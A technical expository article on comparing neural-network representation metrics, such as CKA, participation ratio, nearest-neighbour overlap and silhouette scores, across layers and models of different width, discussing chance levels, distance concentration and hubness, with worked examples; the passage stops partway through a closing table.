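# Comparing representation metrics across layers and models of different width

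## What is being compared, and what a fair comparison across widths requires

A neural network processes an input in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, its activations, and passes the list to the next layer. Researchers record these lists for many inputs and compute scores from them to see how information changes from early layers to late ones, or whether two separately trained networks place the same inputs close together. Such scores are the evidence for some large claims, the best known of which is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024). According to this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, their activations converge toward a shared statistical model of reality, even if one network handles images and the other text.

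Testing a claim of this kind means comparing small models with large ones, and large models usually have longer lists of activations. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that the extra length alone raises several popular scores, so two large models can look more alike than two small ones without having more in common. Before deciding whether this refutes the hypothesis, we need to know what would make a score from lists of 384 numbers mean the same thing as a score from lists of 4,096.

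### The activation matrix and its width

When a researcher feeds n inputs to a network and records the activations of one layer, the result is an n × d matrix with one row per input and one column per neuron. This matrix is the layer's representation, n is the sample size and d is the width. In a comparison of two networks, both receive the same inputs, so row 5 of each matrix belongs to the same input (or to an image and its caption, if one network reads images and the other text). The columns have no such correspondence, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary and the two layers may differ in width.

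Language models usually have the same hidden size in every layer, so their width d differs mainly between models. *From Topology to Retrieval* (Rottach, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 models that turn a text into a single vector for search, with vectors ranging from 384 to 4,096 values. In convolutional networks, which process images, d also changes from layer to layer. A convolutional layer produces several values, called channels, at every position of a grid laid over the image, and researchers have to arrange these values into rows and columns.

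*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to turn a convolutional layer's activations into an n × d matrix. For example, a layer might have 64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid, with activations recorded for 1,000 images. If the values at every position count as separate features, the matrix is 1,000 × 4,096. If every position counts as a separate row, it is 64,000 × 64, and the 64 rows from each image are far from independent. Many researchers average over the positions instead, which gives 1,000 × 64. The underlying activations are the same in all three cases, but compared with averaging, the first method makes d 64 times larger and the second makes n 64 times larger.

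### The scores

Similarity scores compare two representations of the same inputs and return one number. The most widely used is centered kernel alignment (CKA). It reduces each representation to its Gram matrix, the n × n table of inner products between all pairs of inputs, then centers both tables and takes the cosine between them. The table's size doesn't depend on the width d, so CKA can compare representations of different widths. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds the linear combinations of columns in the two matrices that correlate most strongly. Klabunde and colleagues describe more than 50 measures, including some of how closely two networks' outputs agree. Many of the measures that compare representations assume equal widths, so when the widths differ, the researcher has to pad the narrower matrix with zeros or compress the wider one.

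Clustering scores and probing each evaluate one representation at a time. The silhouette, a clustering score, compares an input's average distance to the members of its own group with its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. In probing, a researcher freezes the network, trains a small supervised model (the probe) to predict a property such as a word's part of speech from the activations, and uses the probe's accuracy as the score. Differences in width become a problem for both methods when a researcher compares the scores of two models.

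### What a score ignores

A score is invariant to a change in a representation if the change leaves the score where it was. Three kinds of change matter here:

- A rotation multiplies the matrix by an orthogonal d × d matrix. Every distance and angle between inputs survives. Reflections and a mere reordering of the neurons belong to the same family.
- A rescaling multiplies all activations by one positive number. Distances grow or shrink together, so their ratios survive.
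- A general invertible linear map multiplies the matrix by any d × d matrix that has an inverse. It can stretch some directions and squeeze others, and distances do not survive it. Put input A at (0, 0), B at (1, 0) and C at (0, 2). A's nearest neighbor is B. Stretch the horizontal axis tenfold, and it is C.

CKA with plain inner products (linear CKA) ignores rotations and uniform rescaling, while CCA ignores all invertible linear maps. The argument for ignoring them all is that the next layer can undo any such map, since multiplying its weights by the inverse map leaves the network's output unchanged. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) accept this but argue that a similarity score should not ignore every invertible linear map. Training by gradient descent is sensitive to these maps because it learns first along the directions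 in which the data vary most. Networks that start from different random weights also end up with similar high-variance directions, so the relative size of directions seems to be part of what they learn. In addition, once the width d reaches the number of examples n, a score that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same result for every full-rank representation, whatever the network has learned.

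A score that ignores stretching is suited to asking what a later layer could extract, while one that ignores only rotation and uniform rescaling is suited to asking what training has made prominent. When widths differ, the first kind of score depends on the number of directions in each representation but not on how unevenly the variance is spread across them. The second kind does depend on that unevenness, so nominal width can be a poor guide to how a representation will behave under it.

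### Effective dimension

The usual way to express that unevenness starts from the covariance matrix of the activations. Its eigenvalues λ give the variance along each of d perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is

(Σλ)² / Σλ²

and serves here as the measure of effective dimension. As *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025) describes it, the ratio runs from 1, when one direction carries everything, up to the full number of directions, when all carry equal shares.

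Consider a layer of width 1,000 with one eigenvalue of 1,000 and 999 eigenvalues of 1. The eigenvalues sum to 1,999 and their squares sum to 1,000,999, so the participation ratio is 1,999² / 1,000,999, or about 4. A layer with 1,000 equal eigenvalues has a participation ratio of 1,000. Both layers have the same width and rank, but they will differ greatly in size under a score that depends on effective dimension.

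A participation ratio of about 4 should not be read as four important directions. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which, for a participation ratio of k, the k largest directions typically explained 70–80% of the variance. In the example, the top four explain only half, and the other half is spread across a long tail of small eigenvalues.

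The ratio also has to be estimated from the n inputs at hand, and the obvious estimate comes out too low. For a layer whose neurons are all on record, the result of Chun and colleagues amounts to

1/estimate ≈ 1/n + 1/true value,

provided that n and the true value are large and the inputs have similar norms. With 500 inputs, a representation whose true effective dimension is 100 appears to have 83, and one with 1,000 appears to have 333. A tenfold difference has shrunk to a fourfold one. The error comes from products in which the same input occurs twice, because an input always correlates with itself. The corrected estimator of Chun and colleagues averages only over products of different inputs. On synthetic data with 50 true dimensions it came out close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

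They also tried the corrected estimate on Llama 3, a language model with activations of width 4,096, using 483 sentences in each of nine languages and taking the activations at the last token (the last word or piece of a word) of each sentence. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate fell far below the corrected one but kept the overall shape of the curve across layers, which rises toward the middle of the network and then falls. The ordinary estimate may therefore be enough for a rough profile of one model, but not for comparing a wide model with a narrow one, because the shortfall is largest where the effective dimension is largest.

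### Chance level, ceiling, and the range between

A score can be compared across widths without qualification if, at every width, it has the same chance level, the same ceiling, and the same response to a given change between those two levels.

The chance level is the average score of two representations whose inputs have been paired at random. Researchers estimate it by repeatedly shuffling the rows of one matrix and recomputing the score. Shuffling destroys any relation between the two networks but preserves each one's width and eigenvalues. For clustering and probing, researchers shuffle the labels instead. Many similarity scores do not average zero after shuffling, because any two unrelated neurons correlate a little in a finite sample, and scores such as CKA add up squared correlations, which cannot cancel. Gröger and colleagues write the chance level as a function of n and the two widths,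 and call its growth with d the width confounder. Their derivation assumes equal variance in all directions, so that width and effective dimension coincide. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption and find that the chance level of CKA follows the effective dimensions of the two representations. By their account, the layer with a participation ratio of 4 would have a far lower chance level than the equally wide layer with a ratio of 1,000.

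The ceiling is the highest score that two given representations could reach under the best possible alignment, and it can be well below the score's nominal maximum. For linear CKA, a mismatch in how the two representations spread their variance lowers the ceiling. The same two layers, for example, reach only about 0.06 even when their directions are aligned as well as possible, because one Gram matrix has a single dominant eigenvalue and the other has a flat spectrum, and no rotation can remove that difference. Unequal width alone does not lower the ceiling. Adding 3,712 columns of zeros to a representation of width 384 gives it width 4,096 but leaves its Gram matrix unchanged, so its CKA with the original is 1.

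Even when a score has a fixed minimum and maximum, the values in between can depend on width. In a small experiment, Klabunde and colleagues filled a matrix of 1,000 rows with random numbers, rotated a copy, and added noise to the copy. They then measured the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which is the distance that remains between two representations after rotating one to match the other as closely as possible. They repeated this at widths from 10 to 3,000, along with a baseline in which the rows were shuffled. The distance rose with width until the width reached 1,000, the number of inputs, and then levelled off. The shuffled baseline also changed with width. Pairs produced by the same procedure can therefore get different scores at different widths, and a reader who saw only the scores could mistake a wider pair for a less similar one.

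Before asking whether a score responds equally to equal changes in layers of different width, a researcher has to specify which changes count as equal, and no formula can make that decision. Suppose someone replaces 50 neurons with noise in a layer of 100 and in a layer of 1,000. The two changes are equal in the number of neurons replaced but not in the proportion, which is half of the first layer and a twentieth of the second. Researchers rarely state in published comparisons which changes they count as equal.

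Which of these requirements a study must meet depends on its claim. A claim that two wide models are more similar than chance requires only the chance level for that pair. A claim that a wide pair has come closer to full agreement than a narrow pair also requires the ceiling for each pair. A claim that similarity rose by 0.1 between two model sizes, or rose faster in one family than in another, depends on how the score responds between chance and the ceiling. Permutation calibration, the method of Gröger and colleagues, rescales a score against its shuffled values. It sets a common zero and keeps the nominal maximum at one, so it corrects for the chance level but not for differences in the ceiling or in the response between the two.

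### Estimation bias and dependence by definition

Width can affect a score in two ways that look alike in a table of results but need different remedies. The first is estimation bias, the gap between a score's average on finite data and its value with unlimited data, which shrinks as the researcher adds inputs. The second comes from how the score is defined and remains even with unlimited data.

Holding the two networks fixed and letting n grow tells them apart. Many scores have a well-defined value in that limit. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025), for example, writes both CCA and CKA in terms of how far the main directions of two representations overlap. CKA, unlike CCA, weights each overlap by the eigenvalues. These quantities are defined for the whole population of inputs. In the limit, two unrelated representations have a CKA of zero at any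 fixed width. The raised chance level is therefore estimation bias, and so are the shortfall in the participation ratio and the failure of CCA when d reaches n. The ceiling of 0.06, however, follows from the two sets of eigenvalues, so more inputs would not raise it.

Scores for a single representation can also depend on width by definition. A participation ratio cannot exceed d, so a model with 384 values per text can never match the ratio of 2,000 that a model with 4,096 might reach. Rottach and colleagues found a related effect when they used 15 geometric descriptors of an embedding space to identify which of the 27 models had produced it. The best single descriptor was effective rank, another soft count of directions, with a balanced accuracy of 0.39 against 0.04 for a trivial guess. They attributed much of the strength of such descriptors to their link with embedding width. When they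 compared only models of equal width, they could still identify the right one from the full set of descriptors with an accuracy between 0.68 and 0.89, though there were fewer candidates to choose from.

"More data" here means more inputs relative to the effective dimension, and the usual evaluation sets are small by that standard. Much of the argument over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis relies on 1,024 image–caption pairs, while the larger language models in it have widths of several thousand. A simple check is to recompute the scores on a quarter, a half and all of the inputs. If the difference between the wide and narrow models keeps shrinking as n grows, estimation bias accounts for at least part of it. If the difference settles at a steady value, it comes from the score's definition or the networks themselves, and adding inputs won't distinguish between the two.

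The check fails for scores whose meaning changes with n. The main case is mutual nearest-neighbor overlap, the average share of an input's k nearest neighbors that two representations have in common. With k fixed at 10, each input's nearest neighbors are closer in a larger set, so the score on 10,000 inputs measures overlap at a finer scale than the score on 1,000, rather than giving a better estimate of the same quantity.

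## When distances lose their contrast in high dimensions

Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap and the silhouette both depend on some inputs being clearly closer together than others. In data with many independent directions, these differences shrink relative to the distances. A wide layer could score differently from a narrow one because its distances are nearly equal, regardless of what the two networks have learned. The size of this effect depends mostly on the layer's effective dimension rather than its width.

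### The nearest and the farthest point

In 1999, Beyer, Goldstein and colleagues, in *When Is “Nearest Neighbor” Meaningful?*, gave a general condition for distances to become equal. Take n data points and an independent query point, and let D be the distance from the query to one of the data points. Keep n fixed and let the dimension d grow. If, for some power p > 0,

Var(Dᵖ) / E[Dᵖ]² → 0,

then for any ε > 0 the probability that the farthest point is at most 1 + ε times as far away as the nearest approaches 1. The proof is short. Under the condition, each Dᵖ divided by its mean converges to 1. The largest and the smallest of n such values then converge to 1 as well, and so does their ratio. Nothing in the argument requires independent coordinates or a particular distance function.

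Beyer and colleagues also simulated one million points spread uniformly over a cube. In one dimension, the farthest point was roughly 10 million times as far from a query as the nearest. In 10 dimensions the ratio had fallen by six orders of magnitude, and in 20 dimensions it was about 4. A second data set, in which every pair of coordinates was correlated, gave almost the same results. In a third, every coordinate was a combination of the same two random numbers, and the contrast stayed at the level of one- or two-dimensional data no matter how many coordinates there were.

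Studies of neural networks rarely meet the theorem's assumption that n stays fixed while d grows. In *Deep Clustering Evaluation*, Wang and Ye (2024) use the theorem to show that the silhouette tends to zero. For uniform data, they extend the guarantee to a growing n, but only where n² is small compared with √d. With 1,024 inputs, this condition requires a width well over a trillion. For real layers, it is more useful to ask how much contrast remains at a given width.

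### How much contrast is left in Gaussian data

For Gaussian data the answer is exact. Let x and y be two independent inputs from a Gaussian distribution whose covariance has eigenvalues λ. Their difference has variance 2λ along each principal direction, so the squared distance between them is

‖x − y‖² = Σ 2λz²,

where each z is an independent standard normal number. Since z² has mean 1 and variance 2, the squared distance has mean 2Σλ and variance 8Σλ². Its relative spread, the standard deviation divided by the mean, is

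√(8Σλ²) / 2Σλ = √(2 / participation ratio).

If all d variances are equal, this is √(2/d). The distances themselves have about half that relative spread when the spread is small.

| Variances | Width | Participation ratio | Relative spread of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 768 | 768 | 5.1% |
| All equal | 8,192 | 8,192 | 1.6% |
| Falling as 1/i | 768 | 32 | 25% |
| Falling as 1/i | 8,192 | 56 | 19% |
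| One of 1,000 and 999 of 1 | 1,000 | 4 | 71% |

Suppose there are 1,000 inputs and a query at a typical distance from the center. The first two rows then imply that the farthest input is about 15% farther from the query than the nearest at width 768, and between 4 and 5% farther at width 8,192.

The variances that fall as 1/i (1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on) come from an example by Beyer and colleagues. They included it because the theorem applies even though one might expect the first few coordinates to dominate the distance. The theorem applies because the participation ratio grows without limit, but it grows so slowly that the spread is still 19% at a width of 8,192. If the variances fall as 1/i² instead, the participation ratio never exceeds 2.5, and the distances keep their contrast at any width.

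Cosine similarity concentrates in the same way. It averages zero between two random directions in d dimensions, with a standard deviation of exactly 1/√d, which is 0.036 at width 768 and 0.011 at width 8,192. When the variances are unequal, 1/√(participation ratio) approximates the standard deviation well if the ratio is large. For the layer with a ratio of 4, the true value is about 0.34 rather than the 0.5 this formula gives, because the lengths of the vectors vary so much.

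The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine, so for random directions its relative spread is 1/√d, compared with √(2/d) for Gaussian vectors. Half the variance of the Gaussian squared distance comes from variation in the vectors' lengths, and scaling every vector to length 1 removes that half.

### When distances keep their contrast

The theorem gives a sufficient condition for distances to concentrate. In 2009, Durrant and Kabán proved the converse in *When Is ‘Nearest Neighbor’ Meaningful*. If the farthest and nearest distances become equal, and the sample is large enough for the mean of Dᵖ to lie between its smallest and largest observed values, the relative variance must go to zero. Distances whose relative variance stays above zero therefore keep their contrast in any number of dimensions.

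Durrant and Kabán applied this to data in which a few hidden factors drive all the coordinates, with independent noise added to each. Without noise, distances in such data never concentrate. With noise, they avoid concentrating only if at least one factor reaches a number of coordinates that grows in proportion to d. Suppose one factor adds the same unit-variance signal to some of the neurons in a layer of 1,000, and every neuron also has unit-variance noise. If the signal reaches 10 neurons, the effective dimension, measured by the participation ratio, is 911 and the squared distances have a relative spread of 4.7%. If it reaches 100 neurons, the effective dimension is 108 and the spread is 14%. If it reaches all of them, the effective dimension is 4, and the layer is essentially the one in the last row of the table. If the layer is ten times wider and the signal still reaches a tenth of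 the neurons, the effective dimension rises only from 108 to 120.

This account can also explain why distances did not concentrate in one of their experiments, where the number of independent factors grew with the width, up to 1,000 of each. They concluded that a large latent dimension does not by itself cause concentration. But they had drawn all the factor weights from the interval between 0 and 3, so each factor pushed all the coordinates the same way. If the draws were uniform, nearly all the variance shared between coordinates lies along a single direction, and the participation ratio is about 1.8 however many factors there are. When they made the weight vectors orthogonal, the distances did concentrate as they added factors.

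The participation ratio determines the relative spread of squared distances only for Gaussian data. In other data, large differences in vector length can preserve contrast at any effective dimension. For example, if a layer of width 8,192 has equal variance in every direction, doubling the activations of a random half of the inputs keeps the variances equal, so the participation ratio is still 8,192. But the squared distances now average 2, 5 or 8 times the mean squared length of an undoubled input, depending on whether neither, one or both of the inputs were doubled, and their relative spread is about 42%.

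Separated clusters are another exception, and they show that distances can still be informative when their relative spread is small. Suppose two clusters have unit variance in every direction and centers a distance δ apart. Squared distances average 2d within a cluster and 2d + δ² between clusters, with a standard deviation of about √(8d). If δ² is a tenth of d, each added coordinate separates the clusters a little more. The gap between the two averages is then about one standard deviation at width 768 and 3.2 at width 8,192, although at both widths it is only 5% of the average squared distance within a cluster. If the extra coordinates contain only noise, δ keeps its value from width 768 and the gap falls to 0.3 standard deviations at width 8,192. Contrast in the usual sense shrinks in both cases, but in the first the wider layer separates the clusters better.

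Beyer and colleagues point out that a query inside a cluster has a meaningful nearest cluster, but the points within that cluster may still be almost equally far from the query. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love the curse of dimensionality*, Powell (2022) compared four kinds of synthetic data as the dimension rose. A single Gaussian cloud lost the most contrast, uniform data lost less, and data with 20 or 50 clusters lost the least.

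Real data also show that width is a poor guide to distance contrast, though less cleanly. Durrant and Kabán compared gene-expression measurements with collections of text. For every sample in a cancer data set with 9,857 coordinates, half of the others lay at a squared distance no more than 1.67 times that of the nearest. Distances were much more spread out in a collection of conference papers with 13,649 coordinates. But the cancer data contained only 25 samples and the collection 1,740 papers. A larger sample brings the nearest neighbor closer whatever the geometry, so part of the difference may come from sample size.

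### Hubs

When distances are nearly equal, a small advantage that one input has over the others can put it on many neighbor lists. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, studied this effect, which they call hubness. For each point they counted Nₖ, the number of other points that have it among their k nearest neighbors. The average of Nₖ is always k, so if some points are on far more lists than that, others must be on few or none. They measured the imbalance by the skewness of Nₖ,

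E[(Nₖ − μ)³] / σ³,

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation. A symmetric distribution has a skewness of zero, and a long tail of very popular points makes it positive.

With 10,000 Gaussian points, equal variances and k = 5, the skewness was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 2.1 in 20 and 19.2 in 100. For uniform data it was 0.12, 1.5 and 5.4. The hubs were the points closest to the center of the data or, in clustered data, to the center of their own cluster. For a typical query in Gaussian data, about a third of the variance in squared distance to the candidates comes from how far each candidate lies from the center, which is the same for every query. This hardly matters in 3 dimensions, because with 10,000 points almost every point has others very close to it. In 100 dimensions no point has neighbors that close, so the central points appear in the nearest-neighbor lists of points throughout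 the data set.

Radovanović and colleagues also tested the effect of raising intrinsic dimension while holding the width fixed. They shuffled the values within each column of 50 real data sets, which preserves the distribution of every coordinate but destroys the correlations, so the intrinsic dimension rises to the full width. The skewness rose considerably in most of the high-dimensional sets, for example from 0.8 to 5.5 in a set of handwritten digits with 216 coordinates and from 1.1 to 6.5 in a set of spoken letters with 617. There were exceptions among the sparse text collections, such as a set of movie reviews where it fell from 8.8 to 7.2. Across the unshuffled sets, the rank correlation of skewness was 0.62 with width and 0.80 with intrinsic dimension. They estimated intrinsic dimension by maximum likelihood rather than with the participation ratio, so these results support the general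 point about width but don't show that the participation ratio is the best replacement.

Cosine similarity does not reliably remove hubs. It removed them from the synthetic Gaussian data, where the center is at zero and no direction is more central than another. But the movie reviews, for which Radovanović and colleagues used cosine distance, had the highest skewness of all 50 datasets.

Hubs make neighbor lists less varied than their number suggests. The lists of 1,000 inputs may consist largely of the same few dozen points, while the inputs that *Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis* calls anti-hubs appear on no list. The overlap between two models' lists then depends heavily on where each model places those few dozen points.

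### Other norms

Euclidean distance squares the differences between coordinates, adds them and takes the square root. Replacing the square with another power p gives the family

‖x‖ₚ = (Σ|xᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

In 2001, Aggarwal and colleagues proposed using p = 1 or fractional values below 1 in high dimensions so that distances would concentrate less. For Gaussian coordinates with equal variances and large d, the relative spread of distances is 0.71/√d for p = 2, 0.76/√d for p = 1 and 0.85/√d for p = 0.5. It rises only to 1.11/√d as p approaches zero. Going from p = 2 to this limit increases the spread only as much as keeping p = 2 and cutting the number of dimensions by a factor of about 2.5.

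Mirkes, Allohibi and Gorban (2020), in *Fractional Norms and Quasinorms Do Not Help to Overcome the Curse*, tested eight values of the distance exponent p on 10,000 uniformly distributed points in up to 200 dimensions. Smaller values of p gave more contrast, but this advantage shrank from about 10 dimensions on. On real benchmarks, nearest-neighbor classifiers with p = 0.5, 1 and 2 did not perform significantly differently, and greater contrast did not improve classification.

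A later proof explains much of this. Tyukin, Grechuk and colleagues (2025), in *When fractional quasi p-norms concentrate*, considered vectors with d independent, identically distributed coordinates that are bounded or have thin enough tails. If the coordinates do not fall near zero too often, the probability that ‖x‖ₚ differs from its typical value by more than a fraction δ is at most

2 exp(−d · f(δ)),

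where f(δ) is positive and does not depend on p. No choice of p can then prevent concentration. The result covers the uniform data that Aggarwal and colleagues had analyzed.

The condition about values near zero could matter for neural networks, because many use an activation function called ReLU that sets negative values to exactly zero. Tyukin and colleagues show that for some distributions that violate the condition, a small enough p does preserve contrast. But as p approaches zero, the sum of |xᵢ|ᵖ approaches a count of the nonzero coordinates, so the extra contrast would mostly reflect how many neurons differ between two inputs rather than by how much. Also, among these norms only p = 2 is unaffected by rotation, so with any other p, two representations that differ only by a rotation can have different nearest neighbors.

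### Measurements on language models

Ethayarajh reported in 2019 that the word vectors inside language models are anisotropic, meaning they favor some directions over others, so even unrelated words can have a high cosine similarity. In 2021 Timkey and van Schijndel traced much of this to a few coordinates that largely determine the cosine.

The effect of a dominant coordinate depends on how much it varies across inputs. If it has nearly the same large value for every input, it raises the cosine between unrelated inputs, especially at smaller widths. For example, if that value is 30 and the other coordinates are independent with mean zero and unit variance, two unrelated inputs have a cosine of about 0.54 at width 768 but only 0.10 at width 8,192. Comparing average cosines across widths would therefore be misleading unless the mean vector is subtracted first. Euclidean distances don't have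 this problem, because the shared value cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. If the dominant coordinate varies strongly across inputs, it lowers the effective dimension and gives the distances more contrast, but most of that contrast then comes from a single coordinate.

In newer work, Chun and colleagues measured effective dimension directly and found that it peaks in the middle layers of Llama 3. By the Gaussian formula, distances should have the least contrast there, even though every layer has the same width. A comparison across layers that controlled only for width would miss this.

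The effects of width and size are hard to separate when comparing models. When Rottach and colleagues grouped 27 text-embedding models by geometric descriptors, the models clustered by family and did not converge with increasing size. Three of these models, from the gtr-t5 family, range from 0.1 to 4.8 billion parameters but all produce vectors of width 768, so nominal width cannot explain differences among them.

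The same study measured something close to hubness by counting how many search queries return a given document among their top 100 results. This count is Nₖ with queries in place of the other points. It depends on the model even when the queries stay the same, so a document that one model returns very often may rarely appear in another model's results.

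## Clustering and class-separation scores

A researcher can test whether a layer groups its inputs by class by measuring how far apart the labeled classes are, or by running a clustering algorithm on the activations and comparing its groups with the labels. Separation scores such as the silhouette are computed from distances, so they change when the distances become more similar to each other. Agreement scores such as the adjusted Rand index use only the two groupings, and width affects them by changing the groups the clustering algorithm finds.

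### The silhouette in a worked example

For one input, let a be the average distance to the other members of its class, and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other class. The silhouette of that input is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

and the score of a representation is the average over all inputs. It lies between −1 and 1. Values near 1 mean compact, distant classes, values near 0 mean overlap, and a negative value means that inputs are closer to another class than to their own.

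Take two classes of equal size, each Gaussian with unit variance in every direction, whose means are 6 apart along the first coordinate. All the other coordinates contain only noise. Squared distances average 2d within a class and 2d + 36 between classes, so the silhouette is about

1 − √(2d / (2d + 36)).

At width 10, the typical distances within and between classes are 4.5 and 7.5, and the silhouette is about 0.40. At width 1,000, the distances are 44.7 and 45.1, and the silhouette is 0.009. Yet the best linear classifier, which puts its boundary halfway between the means and ignores the noise coordinates, classifies 99.9% of inputs correctly at both widths.

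A fixed separation gives a different silhouette score at each width. More inputs would not remove this difference, because the formula does not contain n, the number of inputs. Subtracting the chance level would not remove it either, since shuffling the labels gives a silhouette of about zero at both widths.

If every coordinate separates the classes equally, and the means are again 6 apart at width 10, each coordinate contributes 3.6 to the squared separation, so the means are 60 apart at width 1,000. The silhouette stays at 0.40, but the classifier's error rate falls from about one in 740 inputs to practically zero. The silhouette can therefore stay the same when the classes become easier to separate, and a fall in it doesn't necessarily mean they have become harder to separate.

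When classes have the same covariance, both cases follow from replacing 2d in the formula with twice the total variance within a class. The silhouette then depends on the ratio of the squared separation to that variance, so extra coordinates lower it only to the extent that they add variance within the classes. If the 990 added noise coordinates each had a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, the score would fall only from 0.40 to 0.28.

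### Other internal indices

The silhouette is one of many internal indices, which score a grouping using only the data. Another common index, Calinski–Harabasz, divides the scatter of the class centers by the scatter within classes and multiplies the result by (n − K)/(K − 1), where n is the number of inputs and K is the number of classes. In the worked example, it falls from about 900 to about 10 with 1,000 inputs. It nearly doubles when the number of inputs doubles, so comparing its values also requires equal sample sizes.

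In *Clustering Evaluation in High-Dimensional Data*, Tomašev and Radovanović (2019) presented tests, first published in 2016, of 17 internal indices. They generated 10,000 points from 2 to 20 Gaussian clusters, either well separated or overlapping, in 2 to 300 dimensions. When they scored the true grouping, seven indices, including Calinski–Harabasz, stayed about the same as the dimension grew, while seven others, including the silhouette, rose.

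Their data were intrinsically high-dimensional, whereas the worked example added pure noise coordinates to a fixed set of clusters, so the rise does not contradict that example. The scores probably rise because in few dimensions some cluster centers lie close together by chance. With more dimensions this happens less often, and the nearest other cluster is farther away relative to the spread within clusters.

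They then scored the groupings that k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, found in the same data. These groupings matched the true labels better in high dimensions, but their silhouette fell with dimension, most clearly when the clusters overlapped. A researcher without labels would have concluded that the clustering was getting worse.

Tomašev and Radovanović found that G+ and Tau were the most stable indices overall. Both depend on the order of distances rather than their size. G+, for example, counts how often a distance within a cluster exceeds a distance between clusters. Order is less sensitive to noise than size, but noise can still change it. In the worked example, a between-class distance exceeds a within-class distance about 97% of the time at width 10 and 61% of the time at width 1,000, where 50% is chance. If every coordinate separates the classes, the figure at width 1,000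 is practically 100%. The stability of these indices therefore depends partly on the data used to test them.

### Ranking groupings and comparing spaces

In Powell's 2022 tests of 24 internal indices on synthetic data, however, most indices kept or gained sensitivity to the right number of clusters as the dimension rose. This is compatible with a silhouette score that falls to 0.009, because choosing the number of clusters means comparing groupings of the same data at the same width.

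If one of the two classes in the worked example is split at random into two clusters, its members are as close to the other half of their class as to their own half, so their silhouettes drop to about zero. The members of the intact class keep theirs, so the average halves, from 0.40 to 0.20 at width 10 and from 0.009 to 0.0045 at width 1,000. With enough inputs to measure so small a difference, the silhouette is higher for the correct grouping at both widths, although its values differ by a factor of about 45 between them.

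The largest recent benchmark, *Benchmarking of Clustering Validity Measures Revisited*, also concerns this within-space task. Simpson, Campello and Stojanovski (2025) tested 26 internal indices on 16,177 synthetic datasets, using groupings from eight clustering algorithms. For each dataset, they checked whether an index ranked the groupings in the same order as their agreement with the true labels.

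They also give a reason not to choose an index for its stability alone. On one dataset, the Ratkowsky–Lance index had a 0.93 correlation with how closely groupings matched the true one, but mostly because it fell steadily as the number of clusters grew. It hardly distinguished good groupings from bad ones. This index, under the name C√K, is also one of the seven that stayed level across dimensions when Tomašev and Radovanović scored the true groupings.

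Comparing scores between spaces is harder. Wang and Ye analyze the common practice of scoring each grouping in the embedding space that produced it. They assume that an index ranks groupings perfectly within each of two spaces, and that changing the space can alter a grouping's score by more than any change of grouping within one space could. They prove that, under these conditions, the probability that the better grouping gets the higher score need not approach 1, even with unlimited data. The theorem does not give the frequency of wrong rankings. In the worked example, a grouping that puts 30% of the inputs in the wrong class has a silhouette of about 0.07 at width 10, roughly eight times that of the perfect grouping at width 1,000.

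Comparing silhouettes across embedding spaces can still produce useful results. To find communities in networks, Škrlj, Kralj and Lavrač (2019), in *Embedding-based Silhouette Community Detection*, embedded the nodes as vectors under several settings, clustered each set of vectors, and kept the grouping with the highest silhouette overall. On 234 synthetic networks, their method performed about as well as established algorithms or better. However, they used the silhouette only to choose a good grouping, which they could check against known communities, so a difference of 0.1 did not need to mean the same thing in every space.

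Wang and Ye recommend scoring all the groupings in the same set of spaces, chosen because their rankings of the groupings agree. This does not apply to comparing layers, where the labels usually fix the grouping and only the space varies.

### Adjusting an index for dimension

In *Measuring the Validity of Clustering Validation Datasets*, Jeon, Aupetit and colleagues (2025) tried to make internal indices comparable across datasets. One of their four requirements, shift invariance, is that adding the same constant to every distance should leave the score unchanged. This directly concerns dimension, because in the worked example, going from width 10 to width 1,000 adds about 1,980 to every squared distance, both within and between classes. A score unaffected by such a shift would therefore seem to be what we need.

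Replacing two distances a and b with e^a and e^b makes their ratio shift-invariant, because adding a constant c to both distances leaves it unchanged: e^(b + c) / e^(a + c) = e^b / e^a. But multiplying all the activations by 2 now changes the ratio. Dividing the distances by their standard deviation before taking exponentials prevents this.

They tested the adjustments on 1,000 pairs of two-dimensional Gaussian clusters, to which they added up to 98 noise dimensions. Shift invariance alone did not reduce how much the scores varied with dimension, and the adjusted silhouette did no better than the ordinary one. Rescaling an index so that random groupings score 0 and the best possible score is 1 cut the variation by about 55% on its own. Combinations of adjustments generally did well, and the Calinski–Harabasz index was the best of the adjusted indices in their evaluation.

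Jeon and colleagues suspect that the exponentials amplify errors that the other adjustments would have removed. In the worked example, the gap between the average squared distances is 36 at any width, but the standard deviation of squared distances within a class grows from 9 at width 10 to 89 at width 1,000. The gap divided by this standard deviation therefore shrinks about tenfold. A score rescaled this way still depends on the amount of noise, even though shifting or stretching the distances doesn't change it.

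### The generalized discrimination value

Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, designed a score specifically for comparing class separation in layers with different numbers of neurons. They compute their generalized discrimination value (GDV) in three steps:

1. Z-score each coordinate over all inputs, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then halve the result.
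2. Take the average distance within classes and subtract the average distance between classes.
3. Multiply the difference by 1/√d.

Shuffled labels give a GDV of zero, and perfect separation gives −1. When all coordinates behave alike, distances grow in proportion to √d, and so does the difference between the two average distances. The factor 1/√d cancels this growth. If only one coordinate separates the classes, however, the difference shrinks as d grows, and the factor shrinks it further.

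The table compares the GDV with the silhouette in both versions of the worked example.

| Width | Coordinates that separate the classes | Silhouette | GDV | Best linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One | 0.40 | −0.07 | 99.9% |
| 10 | All | 0.40 | −0.35 | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | One | 0.009 | −0.0006 | 99.9% |
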